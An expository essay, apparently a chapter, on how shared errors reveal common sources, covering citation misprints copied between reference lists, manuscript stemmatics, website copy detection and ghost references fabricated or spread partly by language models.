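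Repeated errors were among the hardest to identify from a model's internal activations. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on these activations to predict how the model's 30 sampled answers to a question would be distributed. The probes recognised questions with many different answers well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90), but did much worse on those where at least half the samples gave the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This is what one would expect if the model believes many of its repeated errors and so represents them much as it represents truths, but a probe that was too weak would give the same result. The classifiers in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) were only moderately good at telling whether a model made an error because it lacked the knowledge or despite having it.

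A probe that ranks possible authors would not help with a fabricated citation, because none of the candidates is right.

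## Misprints copied from one reference list to the next

It is hard to find out why a model repeats an error. Scholars repeat errors too, but their reference lists are public and dated, so researchers can often work out how an error spread from one author to another.

In December 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used repeated misprints to estimate how many scientists look at the papers they cite. In *Read before you cite!*, they examined references to a renowned 1973 condensed-matter physics paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless. The ISI database, an index of which papers cite which, listed about 4,300 citations of it. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints. The most common, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

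### Why identical misprints suggest copying

Lewis treated agreement as a sign of truth when chance could not explain it. But a misprint is false, so truth cannot explain why several papers contain the same one. If chance cannot explain it either, the papers probably share a source, and the obvious candidate is another paper's reference list.

Chance matches are unlikely because there are many ways to misprint a reference. In *Theory of citing* (2011), the fullest account of their work, Simkin and Roychowdhury count two misprints as the same only if they agree on every digit of the volume, page and year, 8 to 11 digits in all. Their first report gave 10,000 ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number, but there are only 36, nine wrong digits for each of four positions. They later estimated that a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. If fifty were equally likely,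 each would account for about four of the 196 misprints. For chance to produce the same misprint 78 times, that misprint would have to make up 40% of all independent errors, which they considered extremely unlikely.

Some of the errors also look like copying slips. The author, journal, volume and year are right, but the page number is completely different, probably because the citer took it from a neighbouring entry in someone else's list.

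Each of the 45 misprints must have appeared somewhere first, which leaves 151 repeats. Simkin and Roychowdhury infer that the authors of those repeats copied. They gave the authors of the 45 first appearances the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had consulted the original paper. If *D* is the number of distinct misprints and *T* the total, the share of citers who consulted the original is

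$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

### A model of how misprints spread

People can also introduce a new misprint while copying, so some of those 45 authors may never have seen the original. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled what happens each time someone new cites the paper:

1. The new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the work.
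2. With probability *R*, the citer takes the details from the original. Otherwise, the citer copies them from the paper at hand.
3. In either case, the citer makes a new misprint with probability *M*.

For the paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, *M* is about 45/4,301, or 1%.

Under these rules, a misprint that is already common tends to become more common. Suppose *R* is 0.2, *M* is 0.01, and the paper has 100 citations, of which one contains misprint A and twenty contain misprint B. The next citer repeats A with probability 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, and B with probability of about 16%.

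The number of misprints that have appeared exactly once, *N*₁, rises when someone makes a new misprint and falls when someone copies one of them for the first time. As the number of citations *N* grows, it changes on average by

$$\frac{dN_1}{dN} = M - \alpha\,\frac{N_1}{N}, \qquad \alpha = (1-R)(1-M)$$

where α is the chance that a citer copies without adding an error. Similar equations hold for misprints that have appeared twice, three times and so on. In the long run, the number that have appeared *K* times follows

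$$\frac{N_{K+1}}{N_K} = \frac{K}{1 + 1/\alpha + K}$$

With the values above, about 56% of distinct misprints appear once, 17% twice, and 5% more than ten times. For large *K*, the number of distinct misprints that appear *K* times follows a power law, falling in proportion to a fixed power of *K*. Misprints that appear many times are therefore rare, but much more common than they would be if citers made their errors independently.

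### Correcting the estimate

A small example shows why the first estimate works fairly well even though its assumption is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people cite a paper, with *R* at 0.2 and *M* at 0.01 as before. They introduce ten distinct misprints, of which eight, on average, come from people who were copying. The long-run formula for the total is

$$T = \frac{NM}{R + M - RM} = \frac{10}{0.208} \approx 48$$

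The first estimate is 10/48, or about 21%, close to the true 20%. Simkin and Roychowdhury explain in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that people copy a misprinted reference as readily as a correct one. Each new misprint leads to 3.8 repeats on average, so each reference taken from the original should also lead to about 3.8 copies. About one in every 4.8 references therefore comes from the original.

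The estimate is slightly too high because some people who copy a misprint add another error, and their references no longer count as repeats. Simkin and Roychowdhury correct for this with

$$R = \frac{D}{T}\times\frac{N-T}{N-D}$$

In the example, this gives exactly 20%. For Kosterlitz and Thouless, it lowers the estimate from 23% to 22%.

The long-run formula needs a larger correction because it assumes that every misprint has had plenty of time to spread, but those that first appear near the end of the 1,000 citations have had almost none. When the model accounts for this, it predicts about 37 misprints instead of 48, and the simple ratio rises to 27%, although only 20% of citers consulted the original. The same correction lowers the estimate for Kosterlitz and Thouless to 17%, and computer simulations of the model put it at 15%. The simple ratio can also make highly cited papers look less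 read than others, because their misprints have had more opportunities to spread.

Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the method to twelve famous physics papers, including these four:

| Paper | Citations | Misprints | Distinct misprints | First estimate | Estimate from simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 23% | 15% |
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 12% | 10% |
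| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 58% | 49% |
| Bak and Tang, 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 30% | 19% |

The estimates could differ this much by chance, because a few misprints that happen to spread widely can change an estimate a great deal. The results for all twelve papers are consistent with a single value of 20%, although twelve papers are too few to rule out real differences. If all twelve share one value, the simulations give a median of 18% for it and a 95% probability that it is below 34%.

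### Other shared errors

Edward O. Wilson's book *Sociobiology* misquotes the title of a pair of articles by W. D. Hamilton. Broadus (1983), in *An investigation of the validity of bibliographic citations*, found 148 later papers that cited both the book and the articles, and 34 of them (23%) repeated Wilson's error. This figure is the share of authors who seem to have copied, whereas the first estimate for Kosterlitz and Thouless is the share who consulted the original. The two results are compatible because Broadus could detect only people who copied the wrong title, not those who copied the right title from another list.

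Simkin and Roychowdhury also describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke that traced a misquotation. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage by the philosopher Ortega. Seven later papers cited the Coles and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. Seven papers is a small sample, but several authors are much less likely to make the same three errors independently than to make the same single error.

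Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, used the same idea on the two most cited papers in the world. They looked for "double errors", references with both the wrong volume and the wrong first page, because two authors would hardly ever make the same one by chance. They found that an error could pass to a new paper when its authors copied the reference from a paper they cited, when they copied it from a paper they did not cite, or when one of them had written an earlier paper with the error. *Scientists' referencing (mis)behavior revealed by the dissemination network of referencing errors* had already collected 16,622 faulty references to one of the two, a 1970 paper in *Nature*.

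### Did the people who copied also fail to read?

The first report drew wide attention. Muir (2002) wrote in the *New Scientist* article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* that most scientists do not bother to read the original. But scientists who copy a reference may still have read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a Princeton CITP blog post, describes how its writer often read a paper one day and looked up its citation details elsewhere on another.

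Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated the objection that people who copied a reference might still have read the paper. They argued that, before the internet, someone with the paper at hand could take the details from it as easily as from another list, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the mistake. They counted anyone who consulted a trusted source, including a well-checked database, as a "reader". They later conceded that they could not prove that people who copied had not read the paper, but thought this was the simplest assumption.

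Their method measures where the details of a reference came from. Whether the citer read the paper makes little difference to the accuracy of those details, since someone can read a paper and still copy the wrong page number without checking it. Reading matters more for establishing that the paper exists, because someone who has read it knows that it does, even if their reference is wrong.

A different objection is that the database, rather than the authors, introduced some of the misprints. Stegmann (2002), a medical librarian in Berlin, raised it in a mailing-list post also titled *Read before you cite!*. The most common misprint gave the page as 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann looked up five of the papers that the database listed with this error and found that three had the right page, so the database had introduced the same error into all three references.

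In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted references against the articles. In 72 cases the article did contain the error, while the other 16 references (18%) were essentially correct. They regarded this as tolerable noise. It could still bias the estimate if the database repeated the same error, because each repeat adds to *T* but not to *D*. But even if the database had produced all 78 cases of the most common misprint, the remaining 118 misprints would include 44 distinct ones, so the first estimate would be 37% and most of those 118 would still be repeats.

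Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, noted that it groups different versions of a reference under one heading, so authors who wrote different things can appear to have made the same error. He made this point in *A mathematical theory of citing* (2007), a mailing-list exchange named after a later paper by the two engineers. In the same exchange, the statistician Quentin Burrell complained that arithmetic mistakes in the original work had led its authors to treat copying as the only explanation.

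Authors who repeat their own misprints also inflate the count. For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, 39 of the repeats came from papers that shared an author with another paper containing the same misprint. Leaving these out raises the first estimate to 45/157, or 29%. A physicist quoted in *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, put the share of readers at 50%.

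Famous papers may also be unusual. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied them because other papers have too few misprints. They point out that *R* applies only to citers who found the reference in another paper. Other citers come across the work directly, and they make up a larger share when a paper has few citations. With *R* at 20%, the model predicts that when a paper has ten citations, about four of the citers have read it. For papers in *Physical Review D*, it predicts that an average of about 33% of citers have read the paper they cite.

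An earlier mistake they made provides a rough check on that figure. They had reported that a set of citation data covered more than 24,000 papers from this journal, but 5,735 of the entries were misprinted references. These distinct misprints had 17,382 citations in total, about three each. Dividing 5,735 by 17,382 gives 33%, the same as the model's average, although database errors could affect this figure too.

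### Shared errors in manuscripts

Manuscript scholars had been using shared errors to trace copying since the nineteenth century. According to another chapter of the handbook cited below, the first systematic use was in Gaston Paris's 1872 edition of a French saint's life.

When an author's original is lost, editors have to work out how the surviving copies are related. Paolo Chiesa explains the principle they use in a chapter of *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020). Two scribes who never saw each other's work will agree wherever both kept the original wording, so shared correct readings are not evidence of a closer relationship. But if two manuscripts have the same unusual error, both probably descend from an earlier copy that contained it.

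Chiesa's example is a satire by Seneca that survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L. In one passage S has "ac talibus" ("and such"). V and L both have "actibus", which makes no sense there, so they probably descend from the same lost copy. V and L also share "nimium" ("too much") where Seneca wrote "mimum" ("mime"). This is much weaker evidence, because "mimum" was an uncommon word and two scribes could easily have replaced it independently. Just before that word, all three manuscripts have a form of "fama" ("fame") instead of "faba" ("bean"), part of a Roman idiom that medieval scribes would not have understood. Chiesa concludes that all three come from a copy that already had this error.

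An editor counting manuscripts considers how they are related. When V and L agree against S, the count is one to one, not two to one, because V and L are evidence only of what their common ancestor contained. Fifty more copies of that ancestor would not change the count.

The method can miss relationships between manuscripts. A scribe may correct an obvious error, or compare two manuscripts and take the better reading from each, which removes the evidence of descent. Useful errors are therefore hard both to correct and to make independently. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* notes that some scholars treat an error's usefulness as a matter of degree and give different errors different weights.

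### Detecting copying between websites

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) quantifies these weights for combining information from websites that may have copied from one another. In its example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources mostly copy a third. Because of the copied errors, a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the researchers, even though one of the other sources is right about all five.

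Their method compares two sources at a time. Suppose the sources give the same true value for *k*ₜ items, the same false value for *k*_f items, and different values for *k*_d items. The odds that one copied from the other are

$$\text{odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \left(1-c+\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t} \left(1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f} (1-c)^{k_d}$$

Here ε is the error rate of an independent source, *n* is the number of equally likely false values, and *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies. With the settings that Dong and colleagues used for online bookshops (ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), a shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false value multiplies them by about 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

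Suppose that two shops list authors for the same eight books, agree on five and disagree on three, and that the prior probability of copying is 20%:

| The five author lists that the shops share | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0.5% |
| Four correct, one wrong | 62% |
| Three correct, two wrong | 99.8% |

A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when the error is common. If half of all the wrong listings for a book gave the same wrong authors, a match on those authors would multiply the odds of copying by only about 8, and the probability in the second row would be about 3%. Such common errors are the counterpart of "nimium" in the manuscripts of Seneca, and Dong and colleagues allow for them in one version of their method.

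Using the formula requires knowing which values are false, but finding the false values requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of copying, give less weight to votes that were probably copied, choose the most likely values, and repeat until the results stop changing.

They tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 bookshops, checking the results for 100 books against the covers. A simple majority vote gave the correct authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and adding adjustments for similar spellings and for differences in accuracy between shops raised it to 89%.

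The method also works when the source that others copied is missing from the data, because the copiers still share its errors. In one simulation, the researchers removed the more accurate original sources and kept the sites that had copied from them, and the accuracy of the results did not change.

### How samples from a model compare

Samples from a model are like manuscripts copied from the same lost original. The samples are not copied from one another, so an error they share must come from something they have in common: the model, its training data or the wording of the question.

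Users already know that samples from one model share a source, so a shared error is more informative when it comes from two models that may or may not be related. If both give the same volume and page numbers for a non-existent article, they probably learned them from the same text, or one learned them from the other's output. But if both attribute a non-existent operations research textbook to Hillier and Lieberman, they could have made the same obvious guess independently.

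Each scholar who copies a misprint makes other scholars more likely to come across it and copy it too. Independent samples from a model do not affect one another in this way. A model that gives a false title in 20% of samples is as likely to give it in the hundredth session as in the first. The formula for estimating readers therefore does not apply to samples. If a model gave the same false title ten times, *D*/*T* would be 1/10, but this would not show that the model had consulted the book in one session out of ten.

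More citations can also add evidence, because some of the people citing a paper have consulted it. Even if only 15% of the people who cited Kosterlitz and Thouless consulted the original, about 645 people did. A thousand matching samples from a model that cannot search add no such evidence, because none of them involved looking up the paper.

The two kinds of repetition can be connected, because language models learn from text that includes reference lists. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalls highly cited papers best, and copying may be one reason some papers have so many citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury imagined authors who each cite five random papers and copy each reference in those papers with 14% probability. In this model, about 1 paper in 420 receives more than 500 citations. That would be 44 of the roughly 18,500 papers in the *Physical Review D* data, the same as the actual number.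 They chose the number of papers and the copying probability to fit the data, so the match shows only that copying could make some papers famous without any difference in quality.

Copying also makes errors more frequent in the training text. A model that gives page 118 in every session may have learned it from dozens of reference lists whose authors copied it from one another. It could learn a reference to a nonexistent work the same way.

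## Papers that do not exist but gather citations

A misprinted reference usually still leads to a real paper, which some of the people citing it have consulted. Nobody can have consulted a paper that does not exist, so every citation of it must come from somewhere else. Librarians call such references ghosts. Researchers have closely followed two ghosts, one that is older than language models and one that may have spread partly because of such models.

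### A formatting example with hundreds of citations

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics at Leiden University, was reading the author instructions of an Elsevier journal when he noticed an example reference. It credited Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton with "The art of writing a scientific article", in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* for 2000. Kroonenberg once had a colleague named John van de Geer, so he looked for the article but could not find it. An Italian journal had almost the same name, but it started only in 2002. Volume 163 was also implausible, because journals in the field usually number one volume a year. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one.

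Kroonenberg told Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor who also develops citation analysis software, about the article. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) report in *The mystery of the phantom reference* that 398 papers in the Web of Science, a commercial citation index, cited it. Nearly 90% of them were conference papers. Almost two-thirds of those came from Procedia, an Elsevier proceedings series for which conference organisers select the papers.

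Harzing then checked where the reference appeared in the citing papers' reference lists. She could open 12 of the 20 most cited papers. Six listed it first and three listed it last, as if it had been left there by mistake. She found the explanation in a template that was still on a conference's website. It was a complete mock article for authors to overwrite, and its reference list included the Van der Geer example. Some authors had apparently kept the example as a model for their own references and forgotten to delete it. Two of the papers she opened also contained the template's sample book and book chapter references. Fewer than one in 200 Procedia papers contained the Van der Geer reference, but the series had published nearly 85,000.

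The template does not explain everything. In eight of the 12 papers, the text cited the nonexistent paper to support an unrelated statement. Harzing suspects that numbered references are partly responsible, because an author or editor can't tell from "[1]" alone that it points to the wrong work. Harzing also suspects that typesetting software may have had a fault. For *The “phantom reference”*, Retraction Watch contacted several of the citing authors, who all called the citation a mistake. One thought that he had confused two similar references. Harzing reports in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) that the count had passed 500 by that year.

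Most of the scholars who made these 398 citations had no need to copy them from one another's papers, because the template gave each of them the same text. Someone who saw only the citations might have concluded that they had been copied that way, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did about misprints. Researchers can check the source because Elsevier later changed the year in its example to 2010, so anyone who cites the 2010 version must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the newer instructions.

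### A paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva

The other nonexistent paper, "Education Governance and Datafication", looks much more like a real one. Its supposed authors, Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, are real researchers who published together on related topics in 2019 and 2020. Tay (2025) reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar listed 43 citations of it.

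Some of the papers citing this nonexistent paper are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, although Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, expected most people to blame a language model. People can create a fabricated reference without a model's help, for instance by merging two similar papers or misremembering a title. Tay adds that the citing papers came from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong. Later in the same post he treats the 2019 citations as proof that the problem is older than generative AI, but they can't prove this if their dates are unreliable.

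Printed dates can also be deliberately false. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied invented researchers, such as "Elena Vasquez", whose names language models produce repeatedly. Publications under such names have reached public repositories, and some are backdated. Brzozowski and Chung could prove this because DataCite, which registers identifiers for documents, keeps its own timestamps. Dating a ghost reliably requires a record like this, made by someone other than the author or the journal.

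Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give firmer evidence in *GHOSTCITE* that nonexistent papers were cited before ChatGPT. They found a 2022 security conference paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a talk at a 2021 conference, but that conference's complete proceedings contain no such paper.

### How an index creates a record of a missing paper

A citation index starts with a collection of papers. Its software extracts their reference lists, tries to match each reference to a paper in the collection, and counts the matches. Matching is difficult because authors abbreviate journal names, misspell one another's names and leave out details.

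When a reference matches nothing in its index, Google Scholar often creates a new entry, labelled "[CITATION]", from the details in the citing paper's reference list. The entry has a title and a count of citing papers, but no abstract and usually no link to the text, because Google Scholar has never found the document.

A citation-only record doesn't mean that a work is invented, since many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google Scholar does not cover. Tay's own blog posts have records of this type. But such a record adds no evidence that the work exists, because all its details come from the citing papers. A reader who sees "Cited by 43" may assume that 43 authors have found the paper, and then cite it too. Library software can make matters worse by turning a nonexistent paper's details into a page that resembles a catalogue entry, with an option to request a copy.

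OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two free indexes, instead appear to show only the references they can match. This keeps nonexistent papers out, but if the matching is too loose, the software will credit a nonexistent paper's citations to a real paper with a similar title.

Zhao and colleagues measured how common citation-only entries have become by counting references that they could not match to any publication but that Google Scholar either listed as citation records or found word for word in an indexed paper. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of the cited works are probably real but obscure, though that would not explain a sudden rise. The rise does not show that authors are repeating references to nonexistent papers more often, because a reference could count even if it appeared in only one paper.

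### When a model searches for the paper

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. ChatGPT answered confidently that the paper existed and gave a journal's web page as its source. That page belonged to another article that had cited the nonexistent paper. A paid version that reasoned for longer sometimes found a social media post exposing the fabrication and called the paper fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the request.

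A page that hosts a paper is strong evidence that the paper exists, but a page that lists it as a reference shows only that someone cited it. A nonexistent paper can appear in many reference lists, so finding one more barely changes the odds that the paper exists. Checking the journal's own site for the article, at the volume and pages given in the reference, is much more informative. A model's search can add the independent evidence that repeated samples lack, but only if the model looks for the paper itself.

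Models can also reject real references. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid references and 50 invalid ones, with web search turned on through a third-party service. On average, the models accepted 27 of the invalid references and rejected 35 of the valid ones, so their accuracy was only 38%, worse than guessing. The service may not have given the models their full search tools.

Search tools built for scholars avoid most of these problems by limiting what the model writes. The tool retrieves records from a curated index, each with an identifier, and the model cites only the identifier. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier exists and replaces it with the full reference, so the model cannot invent an author or a title. Tay later tested 100 references from such tools and found almost no fabrications. Some references had small errors from the index, and some real papers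 did not support the claims they were cited for.

### Two large audits

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references whose titles differed, typically by at least a word or two, from the closest title it could find. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and classed 603 as ghosts and 136 as real works with serious errors. An average of 0.89% of papers contained at least one reference of either type from 2020 to 2024, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

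This is probably an undercount. The researchers also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that upper rate, the software would have missed more than 16,000 invalid references among 2.2 million.

The most frequently repeated invalid reference, which appeared in 16 papers, was a real paper cited under the wrong title, not a ghost. All 16 cited "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", but the 2020 paper is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to the button for copying citations on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Google Scholar listed 220 citations under the wrong title. The next most common invalid titles appeared in seven and five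 papers, and the researchers do not say which of the repeated titles were ghosts.

Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes similar cases, in which only the title was wrong. Its investigators contacted several of the authors, learned that reference-management software and other technical faults had often caused the errors, and excluded such cases from their count. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also reports that fabricated references survive peer review at leading conferences.

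Zhao and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They could not check so many by hand, and some references had always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases. They therefore treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. These are their estimates for August 2025:

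| Collection | Excess share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medical and biological journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August, so the estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 relies on projecting exponential growth over the remaining months. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked only one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

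The audit's rules also miss the most-cited nonexistent papers. A reference that matched nothing else still counted as real if Google Scholar had a citation record for it with at least three citations, or if its exact title appeared in at least three records. This rule protects real works that the databases have missed. But the Van der Geer article and the Williamson and Piattoeva paper each have far more than three citations, so both would count as real. The audit therefore provides good evidence about how many new nonexistent papers enter the literature, but little about how often established ones recur.

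Zhao and colleagues also studied who gets credit for the fabricated work. They could not tell which unmatched references were fabricated, so they gave each one a probability based on its date:

$$p_t = \frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t + u_0}$$

Here *u*₀ is the baseline failure rate and ε*ₜ* is the increase above it. If 0.3% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 0.7% fail now, the increase is 0.4 percentage points, and an unmatched reference has a 57% chance of having been fabricated by a model. The researchers used these probabilities to separate the features of fabricated references from those of ordinary errors.

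Names on fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than names on real ones to match any known author. When they did match, the author had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors on comparable real references. Part of this gap could come from common names, since several people who share a name can look like one very productive author. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only papers on topics close to that of the citing paper. The finding fits the earlier evidence that models favour famous names. This preference makes models more likely to invent the same reference repeatedly, because many requests on a topic can lead to the same few people.

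Moderators and journals often fail to remove these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators miss 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

### Why the same ghost appears in many papers

There are at least five ways for unrelated papers to end up with the same ghost, and each should leave somewhat different traces:

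| Explanation | Dates | Details of the reference | Links between citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors copy from earlier papers | Can begin before language models | Accidental errors pass from older papers to newer ones | Later papers often cite earlier ones or share authors |
| A template, index or software tool supplies it | Begins after the tool's entry appears | Identical to the tool's entry | Same publisher or tool, otherwise few |
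| A model finds it by searching the web | Begins after a copy is online and models can search | Close to a page that the search returns | Few, apart from the page they share |
| Models invent it repeatedly | Begins after suitable models are in use | Similar title and authors, but other details may vary | Few, apart from the topic |
| A model learned it in training | Begins after training on text that contains it | Matches the printed version, even in arbitrary details | Few |

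A single nonexistent paper can gather citations in several ways. Tay thinks the 43 citations probably came from a mixture of people copying from other papers, people finding the Google Scholar record, models searching the web, and models inventing similar references that the index then grouped together.

A reliable early date can rule out a model as the origin of a ghost reference, but not as the cause of its later spread. A person could have created the Williamson and Piattoeva reference in 2019, and a model could still have invented it again in 2024.

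Identical small errors are more informative, especially in details that nobody would guess. Suppose people who copy a reference reproduce its volume and page numbers exactly 90% of the time, while two separate inventions with the same title and authors share those numbers 2% of the time. A match would then be 45 times as likely with copying as with separate invention. Nobody has measured the 2%, and it could be much higher if a model strongly tended to produce one set of page numbers. Researchers could estimate it by asking the model for the reference many times without web search.

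Even a perfect match cannot show whether authors copied from one another or from the same tool. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of researchers said they mainly took references from Google Scholar's citation button, while 4.8% copied them from other papers. If these answers are accurate, a shared tool is now a more likely source of identical errors than it was when Simkin and Roychowdhury studied misprints.

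Variation among citations does not rule out copying either. A reader of the Retraction Watch article described a 1999 conference poster that an influential thesis cited as if it were a published paper. Hundreds of later papers repeated the citation, with several misspellings of one author's name and values from 50 to 450 milliseconds for a key measurement from the poster. The poster's authors did not publish a proper article until 2008.

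Links between the citing papers can point to a narrower source. Xu and colleagues found a ghost reference about detecting tampered computer chips that exists only in Google Scholar's citation records. The same group of researchers consistently cites it, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suggest that the group may be citing an internal or restricted document. If a model had invented the reference separately for each author, the citations would be unlikely to come from such a close group, unless almost no one else worked on the topic.

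Repeated invention may seem unlikely because most fabricated titles vary. Xu and colleagues measured this by asking each of the 13 models for references on the same topic several times and calculating

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different titles}}{\text{total number of titles}}$$

GPT-5 averaged 0.51 for real titles and 0.04 for fabricated ones, so 100 fabricated titles would typically include about 96 different ones. A DeepSeek model had the highest average for fabricated titles, at 0.23.

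An invented reference can recur in print even if a model rarely produces it. Suppose 20,000 people ask a model for sources on a topic, and one answer in 200 contains a particular invented reference. About 100 people receive it, and if one in ten of them publishes it unchecked, it will appear in ten papers. Yet someone who drew ten samples would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it twice. Recurrence across the literature is therefore weak evidence that a model is highly likely to produce a reference, whereas finding the same reference in ten samples out of ten is strong evidence.

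*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a study featured by Digital Humanities Now, covers the history of the nonexistent paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva. The study examined 137 papers and found that the fabricated references recombined real authors, journals, dates and keywords, with duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. The recombination suggests that models invented some versions separately, while the duplicates could come from copying, a shared record or wording that models favour.

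### Testing whether models have learned old ghosts

Some have suggested that models repeat nonexistent references because they learned them from published papers. Zhao and colleagues expect this to happen because developers train models on the same open collections that Zhao's team audited. Ansari suspects it happened with the invented paper on depth estimation. Tay doubts it because such references make up a tiny fraction of the training data, which he considers too small to influence what a model writes.

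Niimi's thresholds for GPT-4.1 give a rough idea of how much repetition is needed. A real paper needs about 90 citations for the model to recall it at all and about 1,250 for near-perfect recall. The Williamson and Piattoeva ghost has 43 citations, which is below that range and supports Tay's view. The Van der Geer article has more than 500, which is within the range, and its reference also appeared in the instructions of many Elsevier journals. The comparison is imperfect because a model can also learn about a real paper with 500 citations from its text, abstract and web pages.

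Tay proposed testing whether ghosts that predate language models appear more often in model output than in the literature. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The study of the Williamson and Piattoeva ghost comes closest. Its author had a model write ten essays on data and school governance, and 9.2% of their references were fabricated. One fabricated reference exactly matched the most common version of the ghost. This shows that a model can still produce the ghost, but the model could have found it online, learned it in training or invented it again.

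A better way to separate these possibilities would be to compare how often models produce the Williamson and Piattoeva ghost reference with how often they produce other invented references that are just as easy to guess but have never appeared in print. The models would have to work without web search. Comparing models with the literature would not be enough, because a model that had never seen the ghost reference might still produce it more often than people do, since the names and the topic go together naturally.

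The Van der Geer article suits the test better because almost none of its details can be guessed. If a model receives only the title and supplies Hanraads, Lupton and volume 163, it must have learned them from text. That would show that a model can memorise a citation to a nonexistent paper, but not that it would produce one unprompted. To test that, the researchers would also have to ask for sources on scientific writing and count how often the article appeared.

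When a nonexistent paper's citation is easy to guess, researchers could compare models trained before and after the citation's first reliably dated appearance in print. If the older models produced it just as often, guessing would be enough to explain it. If only the newer models produced it, they would be much more likely to have learned it from print, although researchers would still have to check that those models were not just more familiar with the named authors and their field.

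## How to tell why the samples agree

Dozens of reference lists contain the same wrong page number, the formatting example has hundreds of citations, and GPT-4 named the same two authors in three sessions. These are all cases of agreement on something false. Researchers found the shared cause in some of them and can only infer it in others.

| Who agreed | On what | Shared cause | Ways to be wrong |
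|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 sessions | Hillier and Lieberman as authors of an invented textbook | Probably a real textbook with a shorter title | Any names, but the title points to two |
| Ten further runs of one programming prompt | An invented package name | The model's preference for that name, mostly unexplained | Very many short names |
| Sixteen answers from one model | The same wrong answer to a quiz question | Unknown; perhaps popular misconceptions or later training | Many, since the questions were open |
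| Four models from different developers | The same wrong exam option | Overlapping training text, tempting options, some faulty marking | At most nine |
| Authors citing Kosterlitz and Thouless | Page 118 instead of 1181 | Copied reference lists, plus some database errors | More than fifty likely misprints |
| Two manuscripts of Seneca | "actibus" for "ac talibus" | A lost copy from which both descend | Many slips, few as odd as this one |
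| Authors of conference papers | An article by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton | A template that contained the reference | Practically unlimited |
| Authors of 16 AI and security papers | A wrong title for the AugMix paper | A website's citation button | Very many |

Hundreds of papers cited the same invented article, with the same title, authors and volume number, mostly because they shared a source. By Lewis's reasoning, agreement should be most convincing where there are the most ways to be wrong. Since the details of an invented article can be practically anything, that reasoning would wrongly treat the papers' agreement as especially convincing.

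Harzing and Kroonenberg could point to a template as the cause, and Xu and colleagues could point to a button. Users of a commercial model cannot search its training text for such a cause, but they can change something that all the samples had in common and see whether the samples still agree.

| Test | What it can expose | Has anyone tried it on references? |
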